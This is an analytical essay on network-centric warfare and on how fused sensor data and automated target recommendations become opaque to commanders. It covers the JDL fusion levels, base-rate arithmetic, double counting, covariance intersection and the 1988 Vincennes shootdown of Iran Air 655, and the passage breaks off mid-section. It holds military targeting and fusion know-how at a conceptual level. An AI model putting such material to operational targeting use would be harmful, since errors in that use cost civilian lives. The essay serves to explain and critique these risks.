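# Network-centric warfare and the risks of machine recommendations that commanders cannot inspect

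## The doctrine of network-centric warfare

Network-centric warfare is a military doctrine which holds that a force wins by linking its sensors, commanders and weapons in one network, so that its people share the same information and act on it faster than the enemy can respond. Officers and analysts in the US Navy and the Department of Defense developed it in the second half of the 1990s, borrowing heavily from companies such as Wal-Mart and Dell that had used better information to beat their rivals. It guided American military planning for about a decade. The name is now used less, but the effort to connect every sensor with every weapon continues.

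The sensors produce far more data than people can read, so software now combines the reports, labels what they show and recommends targets. A commander may then have to act on a recommendation without being able to inspect the evidence behind it. The doctrine's founders foresaw some of this.

Cebrowski (1997), a vice admiral on the Navy staff, set out the main ideas in testimony to Congress. A year later, Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) presented them to a wider military readership in *Network Centric Warfare*, an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. Alberts, Garstka and Stein (1999) followed with a book of the same title. By January 2005, when the Pentagon published the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski was running that office and the doctrine was central to the Pentagon's plans for reform.

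### From the network to "lockout"

The doctrine's founders call the older way of fighting platform-centric, meaning that a ship, tank or aircraft finds targets mostly with its own sensors and hits them with its own weapons. Alberts and colleagues divide an engagement into five steps that must fit into a limited time: detecting the target, identifying it, deciding to engage it, conveying that decision to a weapon, and aiming and firing. These steps, followed by an assessment of the result, make up the kill chain. A fighter pilot working alone often cannot use his missile's full range, because the missile flies farther than he can tell friend from foe. He can use the full range if another aircraft or a ground radar identifies the target for him.

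The Office of Force Transformation builds on this modest observation with four increasingly ambitious tenets: a well-networked force shares information better; sharing improves the information and gives everyone a common awareness of the situation; common awareness lets units collaborate, synchronize themselves and speed up command; and all this "dramatically" raises the effectiveness of the mission. The office fairly calls the tenets a working hypothesis, though enthusiasts tended to forget that they were one.

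Self-synchronization means that units coordinate with each other without waiting for orders from above. It needs a shared picture, a set of rules and a commander's intent that everyone understands. Alberts and colleagues imagine tanks that report their own fuel and ammunition levels, so that the supply unit sends more before anyone asks. *Managing the Double Edge Sword of Network-Centric Warfare* (Wells, 2003) explains that the commercial model was Wal-Mart, where a sale at the till sends an order to the supplier without going through a purchasing department.

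Speed of command is the time a commander needs to recognise a situation, weigh the options, choose one and turn it into orders. "It's all about 'time,'" Cebrowski told Congress in 1997. He gave the example of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when American admirals planned by e-mail and video conference instead of formal message traffic. According to Alberts and colleagues, this cut the time needed from days to hours.

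The doctrine draws on the idea of a repeated decision cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The best-known version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Smith notes with some impatience in *Network-Centric Warfare* that advocates of the network promise to "get inside" the enemy's loop, which means acting again before the enemy has finished responding to the last move. Alberts and colleagues call the loop itself outdated because they expect planning and execution to merge into one continuous activity. This would leave fewer natural pauses in which anyone might look at the evidence again.

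The last link is lockout, in which the enemy has no workable course of action left. This idea too came from business, where the VHS videotape format drove Betamax out of the market. Cebrowski illustrated it with an analysis of missiles that home in on air-defence radars. Under existing arrangements, the missiles kept the radar sites quiet but destroyed few of them. When linked with other munitions, they destroyed many sites early in the campaign. "These rates of change stop wars," he concluded. The analysis supports a claim about destroying radar sites, but whether an enemy gives up after losing enough of them is a separate question of politics and will. Alberts and colleagues concede that the lockout hypothesis is "still unproven".

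### The square of the nodes

For the claim that linking adds power, the founders borrowed a rule of thumb from the computer industry. Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a rebuttal by a Marine colonel, quotes the 1998 article as citing Metcalfe's law, by which the power of a network is proportional to the square of the number of its nodes. The derivation is short. Each of N nodes can contact N − 1 others, so the network allows N × (N − 1), or N² − N, interactions. Three nodes allow 6, ten allow 90 and a hundred allow 9,900. (Alberts and colleagues call this growth exponential. It is quadratic, which is a good deal slower.)

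Metcalfe's law counts the possible interactions in a network but does not show how many are worth having. Alberts and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing the gains as potential and warning that connecting the battlefield and merely hoping for improvement could make a force perform worse.

Their own worked example supports the same conclusion, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose a planner needs a particular piece of information and each organisation he might ask has a 5 percent chance of having it. With n independent sources, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23 percent for five sources, 40 percent for ten and 72 percent for twenty-five. Each added source helps less than the one before. Doubling from twenty-five sources to fifty adds only another 20 percentage points, while the number of possible interactions rises from 600 to 2,450. The formula also assumes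 that the planner recognises the right answer among all the others and that searching for it takes no time or effort.

### What the early trials measured

The strongest early evidence comes from air combat. The US Air Force compared F-15C fighters with and without tactical data links as they flew against other aircraft. These radio links pass digital data between aircraft (Link 16 is the NATO standard). Pilots without a link normally depend on their own radar and a controller's voice reports, which are very hard to follow when many aircraft from both sides are close together. Pilots with the link could see on a display where friendly and enemy aircraft were, what weapons their own side carried and who was already engaging whom. Alberts and colleagues report that the kill ratio, the number of enemy aircraft killed for each friendly one lost, rose by "over 100 percent".

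They do not report the two ratios or the number of engagements, or describe the opposing force, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Its direction is easy to believe because the mechanism is plain and they also mention later combat identification exercises with results in the same direction.

The F-15C comparison could not show whether the gain would carry over to other settings. A shared picture is easier to build in the air, where there are few objects, nearly all of them aircraft, and in a trial they belong to one of two sides. Half the picture also takes little effort, because friendly aircraft can transmit their own positions and what they carry, whereas people on a city street do not. Nor does a kill ratio measure whether winning individual fights leads to winning a war. The link gave pilots more information, but they still judged for themselves what it meant. The result is therefore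 evidence for sharing data, but it does not show what happens when software interprets the data first.

The Navy's Fleet Battle Experiment Delta, held in October 1998 alongside an exercise in Korea, tested ways to stop several hundred North Korean boats carrying special forces. The experimenters sent Navy sensor data directly to Army helicopter units as well as to higher headquarters, and the units coordinated among themselves. Cebrowski (1999) told Congress that the number of boats that got through unengaged fell by a factor of ten, with 15 percent fewer forces. Alberts and colleagues add that the job took half the time. They also cite an Army exercise in which a digitized division killed over twice as many of the enemy in half the time, using a quarter fewer combat vehicles and aircraft.

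These numbers are large, but the Korean one came from a mix of real and simulated forces. A more serious problem is that the opponent in an exercise usually fights the battle the planners have prepared.

### The enemy who declines to compete

Hammes built his case on that point. A company that loses a market has lost, because it and its rival were selling the same thing to the same customers, but Hammes asks how anyone could lock out a suicide bomber. In February 1998 the United States faced Iraq with overwhelming conventional force in a dispute over weapons inspections. Saddam Hussein still had options, contrary to the logic of lockout. He dispersed his forces, prepared to absorb an attack and negotiated a settlement at the last moment, which moved the dispute to the United Nations.

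He is just as sceptical about speed. Israeli forces in Lebanon in 1982, and later during the Palestinian uprising, could react faster than their opponents in any single encounter. On his account, this did not help them, because their opponents prolonged the fighting until Israel lost the political will to continue.

In reply to critics, Alberts and colleagues say that they treat the business cases as a source of hypotheses to test and never meant them as gospel. On speed, they reply that the network lets a commander go faster when that helps but never forces him to. The Office of Force Transformation went further in 2005, accepting that war remains violent and uncertain by nature and quoting the strategist Michael Handel, who called the vision of war with near-perfect information a chimera.

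These replies are reasonable, but they narrow the doctrine considerably. If speed is decisive only in some battles, then lockout describes those battles and is no longer a theory of war. The office's best testimony from the 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this narrower version. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, recalled feeling that he had "died and gone to heaven" when he saw Blue Force Tracking, a system that displays the positions of one's own ground units, which are easier to track than the enemy's.

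Enemy forces are harder to track than friendly ones because they hide. Wells describes the doctrine as three overlapping grids, one of sensors, one of weapons and one of commanders and their communications. Hammes argues that an opponent needs to defeat only one of them. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali fighters defeated the sensor grid by mixing with the population. American sensors could not see inside buildings or distinguish fighters from civilians outside them, and the Somali reaction to the October raid surprised commanders. This was a failure of classification, which in this report means assigning a person or object to a category such as hostile, friendly or civilian. More communication links would have sent the same uncertain information to more people.

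Alberts and colleagues claim that shared awareness could avert events like Mogadishu or the accidental bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. That would be true only if someone on the network had the correct information and the others could tell it from incorrect information, because a network spreads errors as efficiently as facts.

Cebrowski said in 1999 that war is "a fully two-sided game", and he predicted that other countries would respond to American precision weapons by spending more on concealment, deception and mobility. He proposed moving sensors in closer and responding on very tight timelines, which would provide more data about an enemy who is hard to identify but leave less time to study that data.

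The replies do not really address Hammes's further argument that planning for uncertainty is safer than planning for near-perfect knowledge. A force that plans for uncertainty will still do well if its knowledge turns out to be nearly perfect, but one that plans for near-perfect knowledge loses when it does not have it.

### Too much to read

The other early complaint came from inside headquarters. Wells quotes Admiral James Ellis, who commanded the American task force in the Kosovo campaign of 1999, as saying that "the demand for info will always exceed the capability to provide it". Ellis warned that uncontrolled information technology would lengthen decision cycles, which the doctrine had promised to shorten. Guidance given in video conferences became garbled as it passed down to lower staffs. Senior leaders could now see tactical detail, and they slipped back into making tactical decisions.

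Alberts and colleagues use the same campaign as a showcase. Video from a Predator drone went to analysts in several places, then almost at once to command aircraft and the pilots who struck the targets. Both accounts can be right, because the link that delivers the video to the pilot also delivers it to the general.

Alberts and colleagues concede that information overload is a real danger. They call for training, a better understanding of what each user needs, and "tools", on which a great deal came to depend.

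### From sharing data to delegating its analysis

A graph in the 1999 testimony shows why, using the example of a weapon that almost always hit moving targets at less than ten miles. At longer range, its chance of a hit was about 0.6 if the order to fire came without delay. The chance fell with each minute of delay because the target kept moving, and at 13 minutes the weapon was nearly useless. Cebrowski said that delays this long were common, that they did far more harm than errors in accuracy, and that shortening them would therefore bring the most improvement.

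He attributed part of the delay to slow access to information, which a network can fix. The rest comes from people reading, comparing and deciding. Alberts and colleagues had also noticed this, writing that the limits on the pace of operations now lie in "the firings of neurons". Larger networks make the problem worse, because each user in a network of N nodes can receive reports from N − 1 others, while nobody's capacity to read grows with N. Once speed is the aim and human reading is the bottleneck, the obvious step is to give some of the reading to a machine.

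Alberts and colleagues take that step in a few pages on "battlespace agents", software such as expert systems and trained neural networks that carries out tasks for commanders and combat units. The agents would direct sensors, alert commanders to urgent matters, find and resolve inconsistencies in the common picture, and draft plans. Their argument for the idea deserves serious attention. They point out that people under time pressure already make some decisions by default, or without the training to make them well, so it is fair to compare the agents with a tired officer rather than an ideal one. They expected a heated debate over how much to delegate.

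Two of those tasks are more consequential than they sound. Software that selects the information a commander must see also excludes the rest. When two reports disagree, the disagreement may be the only sign that one of them is wrong, and an agent that resolves it before anyone looks removes that sign.

The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a system of the time, already went beyond advice. It pools radar data from ships and aircraft so that one ship can fire at a missile that another is tracking. In its first mode, software helps the air-defence commander choose who shoots at what. The engineers added a second mode that assigns weapons to targets automatically, because there were too many decisions to make in too little time. The book that describes this system insists early on that the doctrine is not about turning the battle over to the network. That claim was probably sincere, but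 the book's reasoning about time leads steadily in that direction.

Most military software of this sort is, at least officially, a decision-support system rather than an example of the second mode. It informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. How much the person adds depends largely on automation bias and opacity. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Opacity is the condition in which the user of a recommendation cannot find out what it is based on. The two reinforce each other, because a user who cannot see the evidence can only trust the output or ignore it.

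An order can be opaque even when no sophisticated machine is involved. Alberts and colleagues describe a 1978 exercise called Beacon South, in which Australian F-111 bombers flew against an American carrier group. The crews of the Navy's F-14 fighters had the bombers on their own radar, but a controller aboard ship, working from a different picture, directed the fighters away towards targets that turned out not to exist. The crews could not see the basis for his instruction, and doctrine required them to obey it. The following year the Navy adopted "command by negation" across the fleet, which let F-14 crews engage at will unless a commander forbade it. Alberts and colleagues present this as a lesson in trusting whoever has the best information. Command by negation worked because the crews could check the controller's instructions against their own radar. An officer reviewing a list of recommended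 targets may have no second source, which makes a rule that lets action proceed unless someone objects much more dangerous.

The doctrine continued after its name fell out of use. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* calls it a persistent temptation and reports Adam Elkus's argument that it belongs to a family of ideas, dating from the trenches of the First World War, that promise to paralyse an enemy with a small force applied at the right point. Long wars against insurgents did little to support that promise. The engineering half of the doctrine survived, and its current American form is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), an effort to link sensors and weapons across all the services and allied forces. Its main software for fusing intelligence and managing targets is the Maven Smart System. CJADC2's planners describe the work as sensing, acting and, between the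 two, making sense, a step that the doctrine's founders had mostly left to people.

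## How sensor reports are fused and classified

Engineers call much of this sense-making data fusion, which means combining reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where and what it is. Most describe it with a model drawn up in the late 1980s by a group under the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a Pentagon committee that oversaw defence research. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025), a review of the field, calls the JDL model the de facto standard. Steinberg, one of its creators, says "We made it up" in a history of the model written with Blasch and Llinas (2023), and denies that it has any special authority.

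The model divides fusion into levels by what the software estimates: signals at Level 0, objects at Level 1, situations at Level 2 and threats at Level 3. Level 4 is the management of the fusion process itself.

### From a detection to a recommendation

A radar monitoring a desert road receives signals mostly from rocks, rain and its own electronics. At Level 0, software compares each signal with a threshold and reports those above it as detections. Someone has to choose that threshold, and a lower one picks up more vehicles but also more false detections from sources such as rocks.

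At Level 1, the software combines detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, movement and identity. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) allows that object to be a person, a vehicle or a whole brigade, as long as the software treats it as one thing.

Level 2 concerns the relations among objects. Five vehicles driving at even intervals may be a convoy, depending on how "convoy" is defined. Llinas and colleagues point out that one definition requires only a cluster of vehicles, while another also requires a lead vehicle. Software that uses the looser definition will report convoys from the same radar data in which software that uses the stricter one reports none.

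Level 3 estimates what the convoy may do and how that would harm one's own side. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* uses the level's newer name, impact assessment. Level 4 manages the sensors. If the convoy's identity is uncertain, the software can request another radar pass or a drone.

Fusion and classification only estimate the state of the world. A recommendation to strike also involves choosing an action and perhaps a weapon. Blasch and Llinas treat that choice as a separate function called resource management. An estimate and a recommendation may look the same on a commander's screen.

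Although the levels are numbered in sequence, information also flows from higher levels back to lower ones. Once the software has classified five vehicles as a convoy, it may accept a faint sixth echo in the right place that it would otherwise have rejected. The sixth vehicle then makes the convoy classification slightly more convincing, even though that classification was part of the evidence for the sixth vehicle. Llinas and colleagues warn that such exchanges between levels could continue endlessly and need a stopping rule.

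The labels are not very reliable either. Passmore, in *Reclassifying Fusion*, counts at least ten naming schemes in use at the same time, so "Level 2" can mean situation assessment to one engineer and the merging of measured features to another. A buyer therefore learns little about a product from the claim that it performs Level 2 fusion.

*Data Fusion Group Perspective*, a late-1990s briefing by the group's chairman, White, rated the techniques for Level 1 as relatively mature, for Levels 2 and 3 as relatively immature, and for Level 4 as very immature. The techniques have changed enormously since then, but one likely reason for the ranking still applies. An engineer can check an estimated position by driving a test vehicle with a satellite receiver along the road, but nobody can check an estimate of intent that way.

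### Association and estimation

Llinas and colleagues describe much the same routine at every level. The software converts incoming reports to common coordinates and a common time. It then assigns each report to a track, a step called association, and estimates each object's state from the grouped reports.

Association is easy when there is only one aircraft in the sky. The tracker predicts where the aircraft should be by now and accepts a report that falls close to the prediction. When two tracks cross, a report may fit both. Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom, in the same magazine issue as Blasch and Llinas, describe this problem in air traffic control, where a radar report typically carries no identity or may carry the wrong one, and a false report can look like the start of a turn. In their solution, the tracker runs several models of motion side by side (steady flight, a left turn, a right turn,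 a change of speed) and weights them by how well each fits. It also weights doubtful reports by the probability that they belong to the track. Air traffic centres in 43 member states of Eurocontrol use a tracking system that grew out of this work, so association can be done well, at least when pilots want controllers to find them.

If the software associates a report from one aircraft with the track of another, the error can do more harm than a noisy measurement. The track may keep the right position but acquire the wrong identity, and its symbol on the screen looks as clear as before.

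State estimation is a matter of weighting. Suppose two reports place a vehicle at x₁ and x₂ metres along the road, with variances P₁ and P₂ (the variance is the square of the typical error). If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each report by the inverse of its variance:

x = P × (x₁/P₁ + x₂/P₂), where 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂.

If two reports give positions of 100 and 105 metres with variances of 1 and 4, the fused position is 101 metres with a variance of 0.8. The fused variance is lower than that of either report alone, which is why the reports are fused.

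However, the formula for P does not include x₁ or x₂, so the stated variance would be 0.8 whether the two reports agreed exactly or lay fifty metres apart. A gap that large would almost certainly mean that one of the reports described a different vehicle. A good tracker tests for such gaps before merging reports, but a user who sees only the merged result cannot tell how close the reports were.

### Hand-written rules and trained models

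The software also has to classify the object it is tracking. The older method uses rules that engineers write by hand. A rule might label an aircraft hostile if it gives no friendly identification signal, flies faster than a set speed and heads towards the ship. Llinas and colleagues explain that the contents of such rules came from military laboratories, which studied captured equipment and intercepted signals, and that engineers turned the results into templates for the software to match. Anyone who has the rule can read it, dispute it and work out which condition decided the classification, but the rule covers only what its writer thought of.

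A 2004 paper argued that templates suited a war against a conventional army but not one against terrorists who chose their tactics, weapons and targets unpredictably. It therefore proposed adding data mining. An analyst would search records of contacts, payments and simultaneous activities for the pattern of a terrorist cell, generalise the pattern into a model, test the model on further cases and install it in the live system as a new template. The paper acknowledged that the general model would come from a "small set of discovered cases", and it left open whether anyone should act on a freshly discovered pattern.

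Engineers train a model by giving an algorithm many labelled examples, and the algorithm adjusts thousands or billions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can read it. Such models are still very useful because they detect patterns in images and signals that no engineer managed to write down. Blasch and Llinas note that learned methods may also skip levels of fusion and infer a situation directly from measurements. The software then does not produce the intermediate results (tracks, identities and groupings) that a person could have checked one at a time.

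Both methods often produce a score, and the system raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. The alert's value as evidence is calculated the same way for both.

### What one alert is worth

The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the system examines. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system marks as targets, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it marks as targets.

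If a system examines 10,000 vehicles with a base rate of 1 percent, a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, 100 of the vehicles are real targets and 9,900 are not. The system marks 90 of the real targets and 495 of the others. That makes 585 alerts, so the chance that any one of them is correct is 90/585, or about 15 percent.

Many people find this hard to believe because a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate are good figures for a sensor. In a trial in which half the vehicles were targets, 95 percent of the same sensor's alerts would be right at the same threshold. The sensor is no worse on the desert road, but far more of the vehicles there are non-targets that it can wrongly flag. If 10 percent of vehicles were targets, two in three alerts would be right, and if 0.1 percent were, fewer than two in a hundred would be. In a population of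 millions, even a false alarm rate well below 1 percent wrongly marks thousands of people.

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easy to add evidence. The prior odds are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, or 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15 percent.

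A second alert on the same vehicle, from another sensor with the same error rates, multiplies the odds by 18 again. This brings them to 324 to 99, or a 77 percent probability that the vehicle is a target. In the count of 10,000 vehicles, 81 of the 100 real targets set off both sensors, but only about 25 of the 9,900 others do. The best argument for a network of sensors is that alerts from two mediocre ones are much stronger evidence together than an alert from either alone.

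The second multiplication is valid only if the sensors err independently, meaning that among vehicles that are not targets, a false alarm from one sensor does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two cameras that look at the same decoy from the same side do not meet this condition. If the second camera repeats half of the first one's false alarms instead of one in twenty, 81 real targets and about 248 other vehicles set off both cameras. The chance that a vehicle that sets off both is a real target then falls from 77 percent to 25 percent.

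### Counting one report twice

Now suppose that the second report is only a copy of the first. The first alert went to a headquarters, which passed it to an aircraft, which put it back on the network in a new format, so it looked like a fresh report. The receiving software multiplies the odds by 18 again and displays 77 percent, but the true figure is still 15 percent because the copy adds no new information. If the same alert arrives a third time, the software displays 98 percent, although the true figure still hasn't changed.

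Engineers call this double counting. Llinas and colleagues also call it "rumor-propagation" and "self-intoxication". It affects positions as much as identities. *State Estimation* (2026) works through a case in which two stations keep exchanging a single original estimate, each merging what it receives as if it were new. The stated uncertainty of both stations falls towards zero, which the text compares to the way a rumour becomes "true". By the weighting formula above, if both stations start from the same estimate and merge at each exchange, the stated variance halves every time, and after ten exchanges it is less than a thousandth of the original. The estimated position does not change, so any initial error remains even as the stated uncertainty shrinks.

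Reports that reach a node through a network are often not independent. The same report can arrive twice by different routes, and ten nodes can have as many as 45 links between them. Nodes also tend to send each other finished estimates because raw data takes up too much bandwidth, and a finished estimate does not show what went into it. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, describe traffic networks in which vehicles, pedestrians and ground stations all exchange estimates, and conclude that it soon becomes impossible to know which sensor extracted which information. Even sources that never communicate can share an error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of two data streams that rely on the same map. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, notes that the assumption of independent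 errors routinely fails in these collective settings.

*Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX* (2026) describes an exact correction, which is to multiply the two estimates together and divide by the information they have in common. For the relayed alert this gives 18 × 18 / 18 = 18, and the display returns to 15 percent. But the receiver has to identify that common information by recognising the traces of past exchanges in everything that arrives, which is impractical with limited bandwidth.

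The receiver lacks provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what anyone did to it on the way. Llinas and colleagues wanted every message between nodes to carry this record, which they called its pedigree, in enough detail to keep the receiver's mathematics sound.

### Covariance intersection and what it costs

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a way of fusing estimates without any knowledge of what they share. Their method, covariance intersection, changes the weighting formula by one parameter:

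1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1.

The software weights the two positions in the same way and chooses the ω that makes the resulting uncertainty smallest. Ordinary fusion gives each report its full weight, so the information in the reports is always added together, but here the weights must sum to one. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, then P₁ and P₂ are equal and the formula returns the same P for every ω. Merging an estimate with a copy of itself therefore leaves its uncertainty unchanged, no matter how many times this happens.

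Forsling and colleagues explain that, whatever the hidden correlation, the method never states an uncertainty smaller than the real one, provided that the input estimates didn't understate theirs. It cannot correct an input that already contains data someone else has double counted.

Covariance intersection gives less precise estimates than a method that can assume the reports are independent. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 4, it sets ω to 1, which keeps the better report and discards the other. The variance stays at 1, where independent reports would have allowed 0.8. In a single dimension it always discards one report in this way, so no real fusion takes place. It does better when two sensors are precise in different directions. Suppose that one locates a vehicle well from north to south (variance 1) and badly from east to west (variance 9), and the other does the reverse.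 Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, which is much better than 9 but twice the 0.9 that would be possible if the system could assume independence.

Julier and Uhlmann devised this weighting for positions, but one can also apply it to alerts. Each factor of 18 is raised to a power, and the powers must sum to one, so two alerts give 18^½ × 18^½ = 18. The display shows 15 percent, which is correct if the second alert is a relay of the first. If it came from a separate sensor, the correct figure is 77 percent and the method has discarded that sensor's evidence, an error that can also kill people when the object is an incoming missile.

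Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, though not necessarily for three or more. A tighter bound for two reports requires some information about where they came from.

Even partial knowledge of how reports depend on each other is useful, because most are neither duplicates nor fully independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) quotes a standard result for measurements with normally distributed errors: k reports whose errors have correlation ρ carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry less information than two independent reports.

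Shao and colleagues tested language models, which now do some of this fusing with written reports. They gave four models a yes-or-no question and six reports, three from each of two sources, with each report 65 percent reliable. The prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, so the correct probability could always be calculated. They then told the models to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly. When a source's reports erred independently, this made their answers worse, adding 0.044 to the average squared error, because counting each source once discards evidence unless its reports are exact copies. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse with independent reports and improved them about as much with exact copies.

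*Principles of Robot Autonomy* also recommends continually comparing a system's actual errors with the errors it predicts, and treating a lasting gap as a sign of an overlooked correlation. This is sound advice for a robot that soon detects its mistakes, but a headquarters that classifies people and buildings as targets may find out late, or never, whether a classification was correct.

### Five ways to lose the basis of a recommendation

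A commander who sees "77 percent, hostile" would need to know whether the figure came from one sensor or two. White's list of deficiencies in fusion systems includes "Can't assess information quality" under the heading of user confidence. That complaint covers five different conditions, any of which can cause opacity.

1. The display omits it. The system holds three reports, their ages and the fact that one of them disagrees, and the screen shows a single symbol. Designers have respectable reasons for this, since the user has too much to read already. Llinas and colleagues themselves proposed that software should settle conflicts and check consistency before it releases a result.

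2. The user does not know the rule or threshold. Suppose that someone lowers the threshold in the example above, so that the detection rate rises to 95 percent and the false alarm rate to 10 percent. An alert is now right 9 percent of the time instead of 15, and it looks the same as it did yesterday. The rule may be perfectly simple, and an engineer elsewhere could explain it in a minute.

3. Nobody can interpret the model. An engineer can print out every number inside a trained network and still be unable to say why it marked this vehicle and not the next one. Methods for explaining such models exist, but an explanation can itself be wrong.

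4. The source or date of the data is missing. Without the source, nobody can recognise a relayed copy. Without the date, a report that arrives last may displace a better one although it describes an earlier state of affairs. Llinas and colleagues caution that in a distributed system the order of arrival has nothing to do with importance. They add that most common fusion methods assume equally reliable sources, an assumption that a user cannot correct without knowing what the sources were.

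5. Secrecy bars access. The record is complete and somebody can read it, but this user may not, because it would reveal an informant, an ally's sensor or a company's trade secret.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. A better display cannot supply a date that nobody recorded, and a security clearance does not make a neural network readable. The problems also make each other worse. When an agency removes the source from a report to protect an informant, the receiver loses the only means of recognising the same informant's story when it arrives from a second agency.

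## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced automated air-defence system at sea, which links a long-range radar to computers that can track several hundred objects at once and guide missiles against them. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly from take-off, but the officers who decided to fire believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

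Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The US Department of Defense published its report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report. His team had magnetic tapes that recorded what Aegis had measured and what most operators had done at their consoles. The crew's memories differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist.

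### Seven minutes

The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. The boats had fired on the cruiser's helicopter. According to *The Fog of War*, the Navy's own history of the incident (Cox, 2018), the cruiser had followed them into Iranian waters. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend.

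The table uses Iranian time and nautical miles. The middle column comes from the tapes. The right-hand column is based partly on memory, and the investigators had to estimate some of its times.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, climbing, civilian code | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots | The ship began radio warnings |
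| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, civilian code only | The identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | The air-defence officer told headquarters he meant to engage at 20 miles; another officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | The captain held fire; some of the crew later remembered a descent starting here |
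| 10:23 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet | The air-defence officer heard continuous reports of falling altitude |
| 10:24 | 12 to 10 miles, 12,370 to 12,950 feet, about 380 knots | The identification supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, 445 knots and descending; the captain fired |

Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

The captain, Will Rogers III, learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. A round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of falling altitude and the decision to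 fire. Rogers's superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had agreed to the engagement from Bahrain, but without a live data link he could not check the ship's reports.

### A code from the wrong aircraft

Ships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query that the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 answered in Mode III throughout.

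The identification supervisor read such replies on a separate device, which picked up signals from whatever distance he had set. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the device kept receiving signals from near the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the Mode II code that he saw, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The weather helped by carrying radio signals unusually far. The main computer, which ties every reply to a track, never held a military code for Flight 655. The supervisor had made the kind of association error that automatic trackers make when two aircraft cross.

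An assistant then labelled the airliner's symbol "F-14" on the large screens. Because of the label, the ship began addressing its warnings on the military distress channel to an "Iranian fighter" and then to an "Iranian F-14", which no airline pilot would have taken as meant for him. The warnings on the international channel still went to an unidentified aircraft, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to that channel because he was busy with the climb and with two control centres. Rogers counted the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility.

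The base rate also favoured an airliner. Fogarty listed ten airline departures scheduled from Bandar Abbas that Sunday and eight F-14 flights in the whole preceding week. If that Sunday was typical, airliners outnumbered F-14s by almost nine to one. A gun battle must have made a fighter more likely than that ratio suggests, since Iranian fighters had taken off from the same field during a battle in April. American crews in the Gulf, however, mostly challenged military aircraft. Of the 150 challenges their ships issued in the month before, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew that judged by those challenges alone would overlook the traffic it never had to challenge and expect far too many fighters.

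According to Cox, a sailor checked the timetable for a scheduled flight but found none, because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and Flight 655 was late.

### What the screens showed

Four large screens, each 42 inches square, gave Rogers and his senior officers their main view of the battle. The screens showed every object as a symbol, with its course, speed and a typed label of up to 24 characters, but could not show its current altitude. To see an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select the aircraft at a console, where a small read-out listed the altitude among ten other items.

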